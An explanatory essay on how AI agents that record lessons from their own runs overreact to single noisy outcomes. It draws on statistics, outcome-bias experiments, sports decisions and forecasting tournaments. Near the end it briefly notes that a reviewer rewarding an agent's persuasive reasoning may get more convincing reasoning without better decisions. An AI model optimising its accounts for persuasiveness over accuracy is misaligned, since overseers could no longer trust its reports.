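# How AI agents learn the wrong lessons from a few noisy outcomes

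## Why one result says little about a decision

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents now adjust based on how their past work turned out. Some reread a result later in the same conversation, some write advice into a file that they read before the next job, and some pass their results to a process that rewrites their instructions, their code or the model itself. But a result depends partly on the quality of the decision and partly on luck, so an agent that reads too much into one result can abandon a sound method or keep a poor one.

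Suppose an agent exports a company's sales records every night, using either of two tools that cost the same. Over the last 300 runs of each (a run is one attempt at the task, from start to result), one tool succeeded 264 times (88%) and the other 180 times (60%). Tonight the agent calls the better tool and gets an error because the server behind it is temporarily unavailable. Someone will have to repeat the export by hand. What should the agent change before tomorrow? The task and the error come from an experiment in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). The better tool of each pair in that experiment had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%, so the counts here are typical.

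On these numbers, the better tool fails about one night in eight, and nothing the agent knew beforehand favoured the other tool. Calling the choice bad because it ended badly would be outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by a result the decider could not have known. The agent may still write a lesson, or advice for later runs, and it may well be "after a server error, use the other tool". The harm this does depends largely on where the lesson ends up.

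### Where a lesson can be kept

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture on the basis of its own runs or feedback, in order to do better later. They write one step of this as

Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

where Π is the whole agent system, τ is the transcript (the full record of the run) and r is the outcome signal, which may be a success or failure, a score, a profit or a user's reaction. One transcript and one signal go into each update, and nothing in the formula keeps the update small. Whether the change is in proportion depends on what Π has retained of earlier runs, and on how f weighs that against the newest one.

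A lesson that stays in the current conversation does the least lasting damage. The failure may affect the model's next choice, but it is gone when the session ends. A lesson lasts longer in a memory bank, a store of lessons or records outside the model from which later runs fetch whatever looks relevant. A bad entry can resurface months later, but a person can open the file and delete it. A lesson in the instructions or program code can affect more runs, because every run loads them. In *Continual learning for AI agents* (2026), Harrison Chase of the agent-software company LangChain calls the code and the instructions that always accompany it the "harness". He distinguishes it from "context", the memory and custom instructions that belong to one user or one agent. Both are separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A lesson learned in the weights isn't written as a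 sentence that someone could find and delete, and Chase notes that training on new tasks tends to degrade what the model could do before.

The timing of a memory update also affects how much evidence it can draw on. An agent can update its memory while it works, or a separate job can review a batch of recent transcripts later. Anthropic and the makers of the agent OpenClaw both call this kind of scheduled review "dreaming". A review of many transcripts could at least count how often the server error occurred. An agent that writes its lesson right after the failure has a sample of one, unless it also checks the log.

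Loops that rewrite code often combine several of these stores. In the loop that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes, an agent proposes a new solution, refines the current one or debugs it; a benchmark scores the result; and a "skill writer" then records lessons in a library from which the next iteration draws. An iteration may record no skill at all, a useful option when nothing has happened that calls for one. (Other loops simply keep any change that raises the score.)

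### How a result becomes a lesson

The best-known early procedure is Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). It has three roles, each of which a language model can fill. An "actor" attempts the task. An "evaluator" scores the attempt, sometimes using a fixed rule instead of a model. A "self-reflection" model reads the transcript and the score, then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead. The text goes into memory, which holds only the last one to three reflections. The environment then resets, and the actor tries the same task again with the text in its context. The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

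AlfWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, such as finding a spatula and putting it in a drawer. The evaluator there was a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds of trials. A comparison agent that got the same fresh starts but wrote no reflections stopped improving around the sixth or seventh round, so retries alone do not explain the gain. In a test on questions from Wikipedia, written reflections also added 8 percentage points over showing the agent its most recent transcript.

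Reacting to a single failure was reasonable in AlfWorld. Typically, the agent failed because it believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and the transcript showed this mistake. The agent then retried the same task in the same room, so if it had misdiagnosed the failure, it would soon fail again. The export agent has neither advantage, because its transcript contains no mistake and its next run is on a different night, when chance could change the result.

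*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries lessons from one task to another. Before the agent starts a new task, the system converts the task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with those of all past tasks, and by default fetches the lessons from the single most similar one. It adds these lessons to the agent's instructions, along with a request to discuss whether each applies. After the agent finishes, the same underlying model labels the transcript a success or a failure, without access to the right answer. The system then prompts the model to analyse why the approach worked or, if the label was failure, to reflect on the causes and state how to prevent them. The model writes at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-line description and a few sentences of content. The system adds them to the bank without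 removing any old ones.

In *ReasoningBank*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, Yan and Lee (2026) give an example of a lesson the procedure is meant to produce, which is to check the page identifier before loading more results to avoid getting caught in an endlessly scrolling page. This good advice came from a failure. On a set of shopping tasks, the success rate reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

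In the same cycle, the judge correctly labels the export agent's run a failure. Under the failure instruction, the model must then give a cause and a way to prevent it, although the cause was a brief outage that the agent could not have foreseen. The system stores the resulting lesson under "export the nightly sales records". Tomorrow's task has the same wording, so tonight's lesson is among the closest matches in the bank. Since the system fetches the lessons of only one past task, the agent may read tonight's advice without any lessons from the 264 nights that went well.

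Ouyang and colleagues report that the procedure produced gains of 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points with three different models on 684 web-browsing tasks, which is hard to dismiss as luck in one model. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, later repeated the web-browsing test with a newer model and several runs per condition, and found a much smaller gain. The judge is also a weak point, since it was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To test whether this matters, Ouyang and colleagues flipped correct labels at random. They found similar success rates with judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and concluded that the method is robust to errors of judgement. But the shopping set has only 187 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a difference of three or four points between two of these judges. Random flips also simulate only a judge whose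 errors have no pattern. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) raises a related concern about all such stores, that they fill with misleading experience when the model can't interpret its feedback competently.

### What one failure is worth

The export agent can calculate from its log how much one failure should change its estimate of a tool's success rate. Suppose that before the first run every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After s successes in n runs, the best estimate of the tool's true rate is then (s + 1) / (n + 2). For the better tool, this is 265/302, or 87.7%. One more failure lowers it to 265/303, or 87.5%. The rival's estimate is 181/302, just under 60%. If each tool's rate is fixed, the better one would have to fail 141 times in a row before its estimate fell below the rival's.

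A short record behaves differently.

| Record so far | Estimated success rate | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| 26 of 30 | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| 264 of 300 | 87.7% | 87.5% |

One failure lowers the estimate by the estimate divided by n + 3, where n is the number of earlier runs. After five runs, the first tool's estimate falls by nine points, which can be enough to justify switching tools. A rival with 3 successes in 4 runs has an estimate of 66.7%, which is lower than the first tool's before the failure and higher afterwards. So it would be a bad rule never to react to a single result. How much the agent should react depends on how much it already knew, and a lesson that records the failure without the 300 earlier runs omits that information.

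The usual measure of how far an observed success rate may lie from the true one is the standard error,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed rate. For 264 of 300 it is 1.9 percentage points, for 4 of 5 it is 18. The standard error of the difference between two tools is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 3.4 points. The observed gap of 28 points is more than eight times that, so the agent can be confident about which tool is better.

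Smaller gaps are much harder to establish. Say one option truly succeeds 80% of the time and the other 85%, and the aim is a test at the usual 5% significance level that detects the difference in 80% of attempts. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For it to do so four times in five, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

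n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

runs of each option. At one export a night that is nearly five years. The same formula asks for only about 35 runs of each to tell 88% from 60%. There is some comfort in this, since the comparisons that need the most data are those where a wrong choice costs least: between 80% and 85%, one extra failure in twenty runs. It also helps to try both options on the same tasks and analyse the differences task by task, which removes the luck of having drawn easier tasks for one of them.

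With very few runs, even the standard error is misleading. A tool with 5 successes in 5 runs has a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were known to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates and found that intervals based on the standard error were too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend, among other methods, the uniform prior used above, which gives a 95% interval for the tool's success rate from 54% to over 99%.

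An agent's results vary even when nothing about the agent has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software faults. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at "temperature 0", the setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word, because the hardware and the environment add small differences of their own. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of the text. One agent solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. On the 37% of tasks that it solved in some attempts but not others, whether it would have written a lesson from success or from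 failure depended on which attempt was used.

People who build agents make the same mistake about their own changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, with no repeated runs to justify that precision. The overall lead included a lead of 0.300 on one task.

Psychologists use the term "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that a small sample will resemble its population as closely as a large one does. Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, a reprint of their 1971 article, report asking people at two psychologists' meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23). They asked how likely it was that 10 further subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%, even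 though the respondents had training in statistics. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the chance is a little under one half. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same belief in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. Participants expected short series of coin flips to be more balanced than they are, but they also underestimated how close large samples come to the expected share of heads. An agent with both errors would give too much weight to tonight's failure and too little to the 300 runs in the log.

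### Noise, bias and change

More runs fix only the problem of noise, which is variation in outcomes that does not come from the quality of the decision. Noise averages out, and four times as many runs halve the standard error. A judge who makes random errors adds this kind of noise. If a judge who is right 72.7% of the time labelled the export runs, and erred equally often on successes and failures, the better tool would appear to succeed in about 67% of runs and the rival in about 55%. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 13, and telling the tools apart would take about 230 runs of each instead of 35. Enough runs would still show which tool is better.

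More runs do not correct a biased measure. Suppose that 100 of the rival's 120 failures were silent, meaning the rival reported completion but delivered a file with rows missing. Someone relying on the completion message would credit the rival with 280 successes in 300 runs and prefer it to the tool with 264. Another thousand runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Signals that arrive soon after the action often have this defect. The completion message arrives within seconds, but an accountant finds the missing rows only when closing the month. The remedy is to measure something else or to measure later.

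The arithmetic with 141 failures applies only if each tool's success rate is fixed, but tools can break. Suppose there was a 1% chance, before tonight, that the better tool had broken and would now fail every time. A working tool fails 12% of the time, so one failure raises the probability that the tool is broken to about 8%. Two failures in a row raise it to 41%, and three to 85%. The rival becomes the better choice once that probability passes 32%. On these assumptions, the agent should stay with its tool after one failure and switch after two.

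Whether an agent should switch tools after two failures or after 141 depends only on whether it assumes the tool can break, and the outcomes alone do not settle that at first. Other evidence may settle it. A single error message saying that the account has been closed justifies switching at once. A record that all past failures were independent one-off events is a reason to keep using the tool, and Nakayashiki included such a statement in half of the test cases for this reason. Where it was absent, an agent could reasonably read a recent failure as a sign of a current fault. The caution that protects an agent from noise also slows its response when something really has broken. An agent that had learned to ignore server errors would keep calling a broken tool every night, because 264 entries in its log would support doing so.

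## How people judge decisions by their results

The export agent has a log showing that it chose the right tool. People with an equally complete record still rate a decision lower when it turns out badly. The standard evidence is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments designed to remove the good reasons for taking the result into account.

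### The physician and the gambler

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The case had two versions, which differed only in whether the operation succeeded or the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (both options equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

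Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success. The real effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs. When the ratings differed, the success was rated higher almost five times as often as the failure.

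Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students afterwards whether a decision's result should affect its rating. Seven said no, though all seven had let results affect their ratings, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had rated decisions 0.29 to 1.43 points higher when they turned out well.

Students might still have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, so the third experiment used gambles. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel determined whether the gamble won, and the instructions stated that he knew nothing relevant that the students didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have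 won (9.3).

The effect was smaller when students predicted a physician's future competence on a 100-point scale, knowing that other hospital staff would perform the operation. After Baron and Hershey excluded the students who thought results should count, a good result raised the remaining students' predictions by about 3 points.

The last experiment most closely resembles deciding whether to trust someone with the next job. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the "mystery deck". The other student drew once from each deck and either won twice or lost twice.

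If the mystery deck came first and every proportion of red was equally likely beforehand, drawing one red card raises the chance of another to 2/3, and drawing one black card lowers the chance of red to 1/3. Switching to the ordinary deck, where the chance is even, is therefore a mistake after a win but the right move after a loss. The other student switched either way, so the loser had made the better decision. But 13 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and only 1 became less willing. For the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds.

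### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating.

| Who chose the operation | Study | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
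|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Researchers usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. In the replication, it was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. An effect of 0.8 is large by convention. The 1988 values for the same two cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are hard to compare with the replication's because the design changed. Participants rated the physician and the patient about equally after a success, but were harsher on the physician after a failure.

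Some of this may not be bias by the participants' own standards. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether people should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the opposite of what the students had said in 1988. The 44 people who answered 1 or 2 also rated successes higher (d = 0.64), though with so few people the plausible range runs from 0.21 to 1.08. Participants answered this question after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. Before they could rate anything, they also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which must have drawn their attention to the result.

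### Close games and shots off the post

People rating an imaginary physician have nothing at stake. In professional sport, the people judging decisions are experts with money and jobs at stake, and some results are almost pure luck.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared what basketball coaches did after narrow losses and narrow wins. Their data covered more than 20,000 games in the top American league, as Price describes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after, so a coach learns very little from losing by one point rather than winning by one. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, and the probability of a change dropped sharply between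 a one-point loss and a one-point win. BYU News, from the economists' university, reports a wider gap in *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, with changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins.

A second test used free throws, the unopposed shots that a player takes after a foul. A coach has almost no influence on how many the opponents make. But when they made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. This effect is small, but ideally it would be zero. The opponents' free-throw percentage was strongly related to the final score but hardly at all to the margin that betting markets predicted, so the markets did not foresee this luck.

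Teams fire coaches for losing, so a coach who fears for his job has a reason to be seen changing something, even if he has not misjudged anything. Line-up data cannot distinguish that motive from a mistaken belief. In either case the changes seem to hurt, since the economists estimate from their model that they lead to about one extra loss per team per season. *Replication* (2023) found the same jump again in that league, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some of the data.

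Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, collected more than 13,000 football (soccer) shots that hit the post or crossbar. Of these, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to their article *Skill vs luck* in The Conversation. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players who scored and those who missed. Journalists still gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

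The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, because a match rating may be meant to reward goals. Giving scorers more playing time is harder to justify, since playing time should depend on how well someone will play next, and the scorers neither played better afterwards nor had better prospects in the next match. Ferguson (2025) found the same bias with harsher consequences for professional football players. After narrow team losses, coaches cut players' ratings sharply and turnover tripled. The bias was stronger where performance measures were incomplete and coaches relied more on their own judgement.

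### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey expected outcome bias because judging decisions by their results is usually sensible, and people keep doing it when it isn't. It is sensible when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably suspect a bad decision until an inquiry finds otherwise.

How strong the suspicion should be follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a hospital reviewer knows that a bypass patient died, but not whether the physician had checked the patient's history for warning signs. Say 10% of physicians skip the check, and their patients die 24% of the time instead of 8%. Then

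P(skipped | died) = (0.10 × 0.24) / (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90 × 0.08) = 25%

The death raises the probability that the check was not done properly from 10% to 25%. That may justify opening the file, but three out of four such deaths still follow a proper check. A successful operation lowers the probability only to about 8%, because most patients survive with or without a proper check.

Now the reviewer opens the file and sees that the physician did make the check. The probability of a skipped check falls to zero, and the death can no longer raise it. The death would also be uninformative if patients died equally often with and without the check. So a result is evidence about the quality of a decision only if the judge doesn't know everything the decider knew or did, and what the judge doesn't know affects how likely that result was. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information,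 so the result should not have changed their judgments. They were biased unless they disbelieved the instructions, which gave them no good reason for doubt.

American judges have disagreed on this point. *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), a law review article, discusses a case in which a police officer killed a driver who turned out to be unarmed. The appeals court's majority held that this fact was irrelevant because jurors should judge the officer only on what he knew at the time. Four other judges thought it could help the jury. By Baron and Hershey's reasoning, whether it helps depends on what the jury already knows. The fact adds nothing if everyone agrees on what the officer saw, but if the jury has only his word that the driver seemed to be reaching for a gun, it has some bearing on whether to believe him.

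Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, later criticised other research on the subject for failing to show that judging by results was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". In its plain form, this is the fallacy of reasoning that bad decisions lead to bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. Anyone who reasons only this far commits the fallacy, but the hospital calculation avoids it by also counting how often careful physicians lose patients. Its result, 25%, is far from conclusive. Lipshitz also argued, more convincingly, that one can study how people judge by results without first settling whether they are wrong to do so.

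Another proper use of results is to revise the odds for the next decision. A card drawn from the mystery deck helps predict the next card, but a card drawn from a deck known to be half red does not if it is put back and the deck is reshuffled. Revising the odds is useful only when similar decisions recur, as they usually do for agents. After tonight's failure, the export agent should therefore slightly lower its estimate of the better tool but not change its opinion of tonight's choice.

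If a model reviewing an agent's work reads the full transcript and the log, it has roughly the same information the agent had, so the result should hardly affect its view of the choice. If it gets only a short summary marked "failed", the failure is a fair reason to suspect a mistake and look at the transcript.

### Hindsight bias is a different error

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more likely after it happens than it seemed before. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) found that people who learned how a situation had ended rated that ending as more probable, mostly without noticing that the knowledge had influenced them. They then overestimated what they would have known without it and what other people had known.

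Someone who hears of the patient's death and decides that the risk must have been well above 8% shows hindsight bias. Outcome bias is rating the physician lower because of the death, even while accepting the 8% figure. Baron and Hershey could separate the two because they stated the probabilities, which limited hindsight bias. Outside an experiment, the effects usually add together, since the judge first overestimates the risk and then blames the physician for taking it.

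Hindsight bias and outcome bias need different remedies. Writing down the odds before the result arrives protects against hindsight bias, and an agent's log does this automatically. It does not prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found that bias in people who had the odds in front of them, and knowing about it was not enough to prevent it either. They suggest reviewing a bad result from the decider's position at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing attention to the decider's intentions before people gave their ratings reduced the bias. Organisations can also hold people accountable for how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

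### Language models as judges

When an agent reviews its own past runs, a language model does the judging, and there is little direct evidence on how well language models separate decisions from results. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 experiment in which Almeida and colleagues used language models to repeat a study of hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility. The models showed much larger effects than people had. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgements shifted in the direction of hindsight when they saw a patient's complete clinical timeline. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models explain a failure differently when they acted than when they observed, which suggests that an agent's review of its own run may not match a review by a separate model.

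These findings don't show whether a model that accepts the 8% risk would still rate the physician lower after a death. Baron and Hershey's design could easily test this, because the same model can rate both versions in separate conversations with no memory of the other, which was impossible with students. The cases would have to be new, because descriptions of the originals are probably in the training data and a model may recognise what the test is for.

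One possible remedy is to tell the model to judge a decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and Nakayashiki tried a note like this on models that write lessons. Such an instruction may not help much, because most of the students in the 1988 study already agreed with it and still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

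## What forecasters learn from questions that resolve

Forecasters get feedback that a physician deciding on a single operation doesn't, because they write down a probability before anyone knows the result, and they do this for many questions. A question resolves when the event happens or the deadline passes without it. Forecasters' records show how much people can learn from outcomes that are partly luck, and how many outcomes that takes.

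### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%.

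| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. In general, if p is the true chance, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, 0.21 in this example, comes from luck that no forecaster can avoid. The second comes from the forecaster's own error and is only 0.01 when the forecast is ten points off. Since the second term is zero only when f equals p, forecasters can't expect to gain by reporting a probability they don't believe.

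On any one question, the better forecaster wins by 0.07 or loses by 0.13. That difference has a standard deviation of 0.0917 around its average of 0.01, so the number of such questions needed before the expected gap is twice its standard error is

n = (2 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 336

When the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% is still ahead of one who says 70% in 35% of cases after ten questions, and in about 12% after 100. A forecaster who moved from 70% to 60% after one bad result would therefore have made a perfect forecast worse, and might not find out for years. Larger errors show up sooner. If the second forecaster had said 50% instead of 60%, 84 questions would have been enough to tell the two apart.

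### Small changes and good starting points

The largest body of evidence on real forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament and won it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Each question had a deadline and an answer anyone could check. One question was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question resolved.

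In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions. They split each person's questions into two random halves and compared how the person changed forecasts in one half with their accuracy in the other, so a lucky set of questions could not make a habit look good. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 between the halves, so scores over dozens of questions do reveal skill.

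The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points between them. Atanasov and colleagues divided the group at the median for how often people changed their forecasts and for how far they moved. These are the average Brier scores, divided by two because the project used a version of the formula that doubles every score:

| | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
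| Frequent | 0.146 | 0.187 |
| Infrequent | 0.197 | 0.216 |

To test whether forecasters should make smaller changes, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecast on each question as if all their changes had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones.

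People who made small changes owed most of their advantage to better first forecasts, which left them less to correct, rather than to holding back. People who frequently changed their forecasts started out no better than anyone else but improved as news came in. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

The project also gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in how to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and combine several sources. Nobody told them to make small changes to their forecasts, but their changes were on average 12% smaller than those of untrained forecasters, and their accuracy improved. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller changes account for 29% of the improvement, with a plausible range of 9 to 55%.

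An agent told never to change an estimate by more than five points would copy the forecasters' habit of making small changes, but not the well-grounded starting estimates that made the habit work. Small changes suit the export agent because it has a long log, but they would keep an agent that started from a guess wrong for longer.

### Forecasts that scatter

A forecaster can be wrong on average, lack information, or give answers that vary for reasons unrelated to the event. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model that estimates how much each of these contributes to a group's Brier score. They use "noise" to mean scatter in the forecasts, not luck in the outcomes.

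In one example, a forecaster must estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. The right answer is 25%, but the forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two. The forecast becomes 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts are right on average, so they are unbiased, but each is 25 points off. The expected Brier score rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, which is no better than always forecasting 50%. An agent that raises its estimate after every lucky run and lowers it after every unlucky one creates the same kind of noise in its forecasts.

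The model covers forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. Each percentage in the table is the estimated reduction in the first group's Brier score due to one source.

| Comparison | Brier score | Less scatter | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 → 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
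| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Each season, the project grouped the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams for the next season. The project's training was meant to correct biases such as ignoring base rates, but nearly all of its estimated benefit came from reducing scatter in the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all scatter would cut ordinary forecasters' error scores roughly in half, about twice the reduction from removing all bias.

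These shares are less certain than they look. They add up to less than the observed improvement, and the scatter term can absorb whatever the model fails to explain. Satopää and colleagues tried to rule this out with simulated data. The superforecasters were also selected for their accuracy, so the last comparison cannot show that putting people in elite teams caused the whole gain. The result for training is firmer because people were randomly assigned to receive it.

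Averaging is an easy way to reduce scatter. If a hundred people each hear the result of a different irrelevant coin toss, their average forecast will be close to 25%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of tournament forecasts works almost entirely by reducing scatter. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

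### Judging forecasters by results or by reasoning

One alternative to judging forecasters by unreliable single results is to judge them by how they think. The Good Judgment Project tested this with 1,850 people and 137 questions in the tournament's last season, from August 2014 to June 2015. The project gave forecasters in the three main groups the same 90-minute course, then randomly assigned them to be accountable for outcomes, for process, or for both.

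The outcome group saw their Brier scores whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as forecasting more often per question and opening links to news stories. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated the usefulness of each person's written reasoning. The process group could see how questions turned out, but got their Brier scores only after the season ended.

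The outcome group's average forecast was the most accurate, scoring 0.14 on the scale used above, against 0.165 for the process group and 0.15 for the group accountable for both. The gap between individuals was smaller, about 0.01, and barely statistically significant. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, as one would expect if its members were learning from their scores.

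These results don't justify outcome bias. The forecasters saw results on more than 130 questions over ten months, with clear answers and a score that rewarded honest probabilities. Someone who reacts to one failed operation has none of these advantages. The experiment also tested only one way of scoring a process. More detailed feedback or better rules might have closed the gap, and outcomes could lose their advantage where results are rarer or arrive later.

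Still, explanations from the process group persuaded readers more often, with 10.6% of readings leading the reader to change a forecast, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. But when readers changed their forecasts, they gained no more accuracy from the process group's explanations than from the outcome group's. A reviewer that rewards an agent for convincing reasoning may therefore get more convincing reasoning without better decisions.

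### Too much reaction and too little

Nobody knows the true probability of a political event, so the tournament cannot show exactly how much a forecaster should have changed a forecast after a piece of news. Experiments with balls and cards can show the correct size of a revision. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Massey and Wu asked people to judge whether a change had happened.

A computer drew red and blue balls, starting from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Participants knew this chance and the contents of both bins, which was enough to work out the right answer.

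The same blue ball can mean very different things. Suppose the bins are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 2.5%. A blue ball on the first draw raises the probability that the switch has happened from 2.5% to

(0.025 × 0.6) / (0.025 × 0.6 + 0.975 × 0.4) = 3.7%

If the bins are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, one blue ball raises that chance to 69%. A participant should almost ignore the ball in the first case but change their mind in the second.

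In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they started when the probability was only 11% on average. In the condition with the clearest evidence and the most frequent switches, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have and got 64% right, compared with 69% for ideal reasoning.

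Massey and Wu call this "system neglect". People react mainly to what they have just seen and too little to the system that produced it. They therefore tend to overreact where change is rare and evidence is weak, and to underreact where change is common and evidence is strong. In another experiment, 40 people stated the probability of a switch after each ball. They underreacted in 11 of 12 conditions, but the underreaction was again greatest where evidence was clearest and switches most frequent. Learning after each series whether a switch had occurred helped somewhat early in the session, but did not eliminate the neglect.

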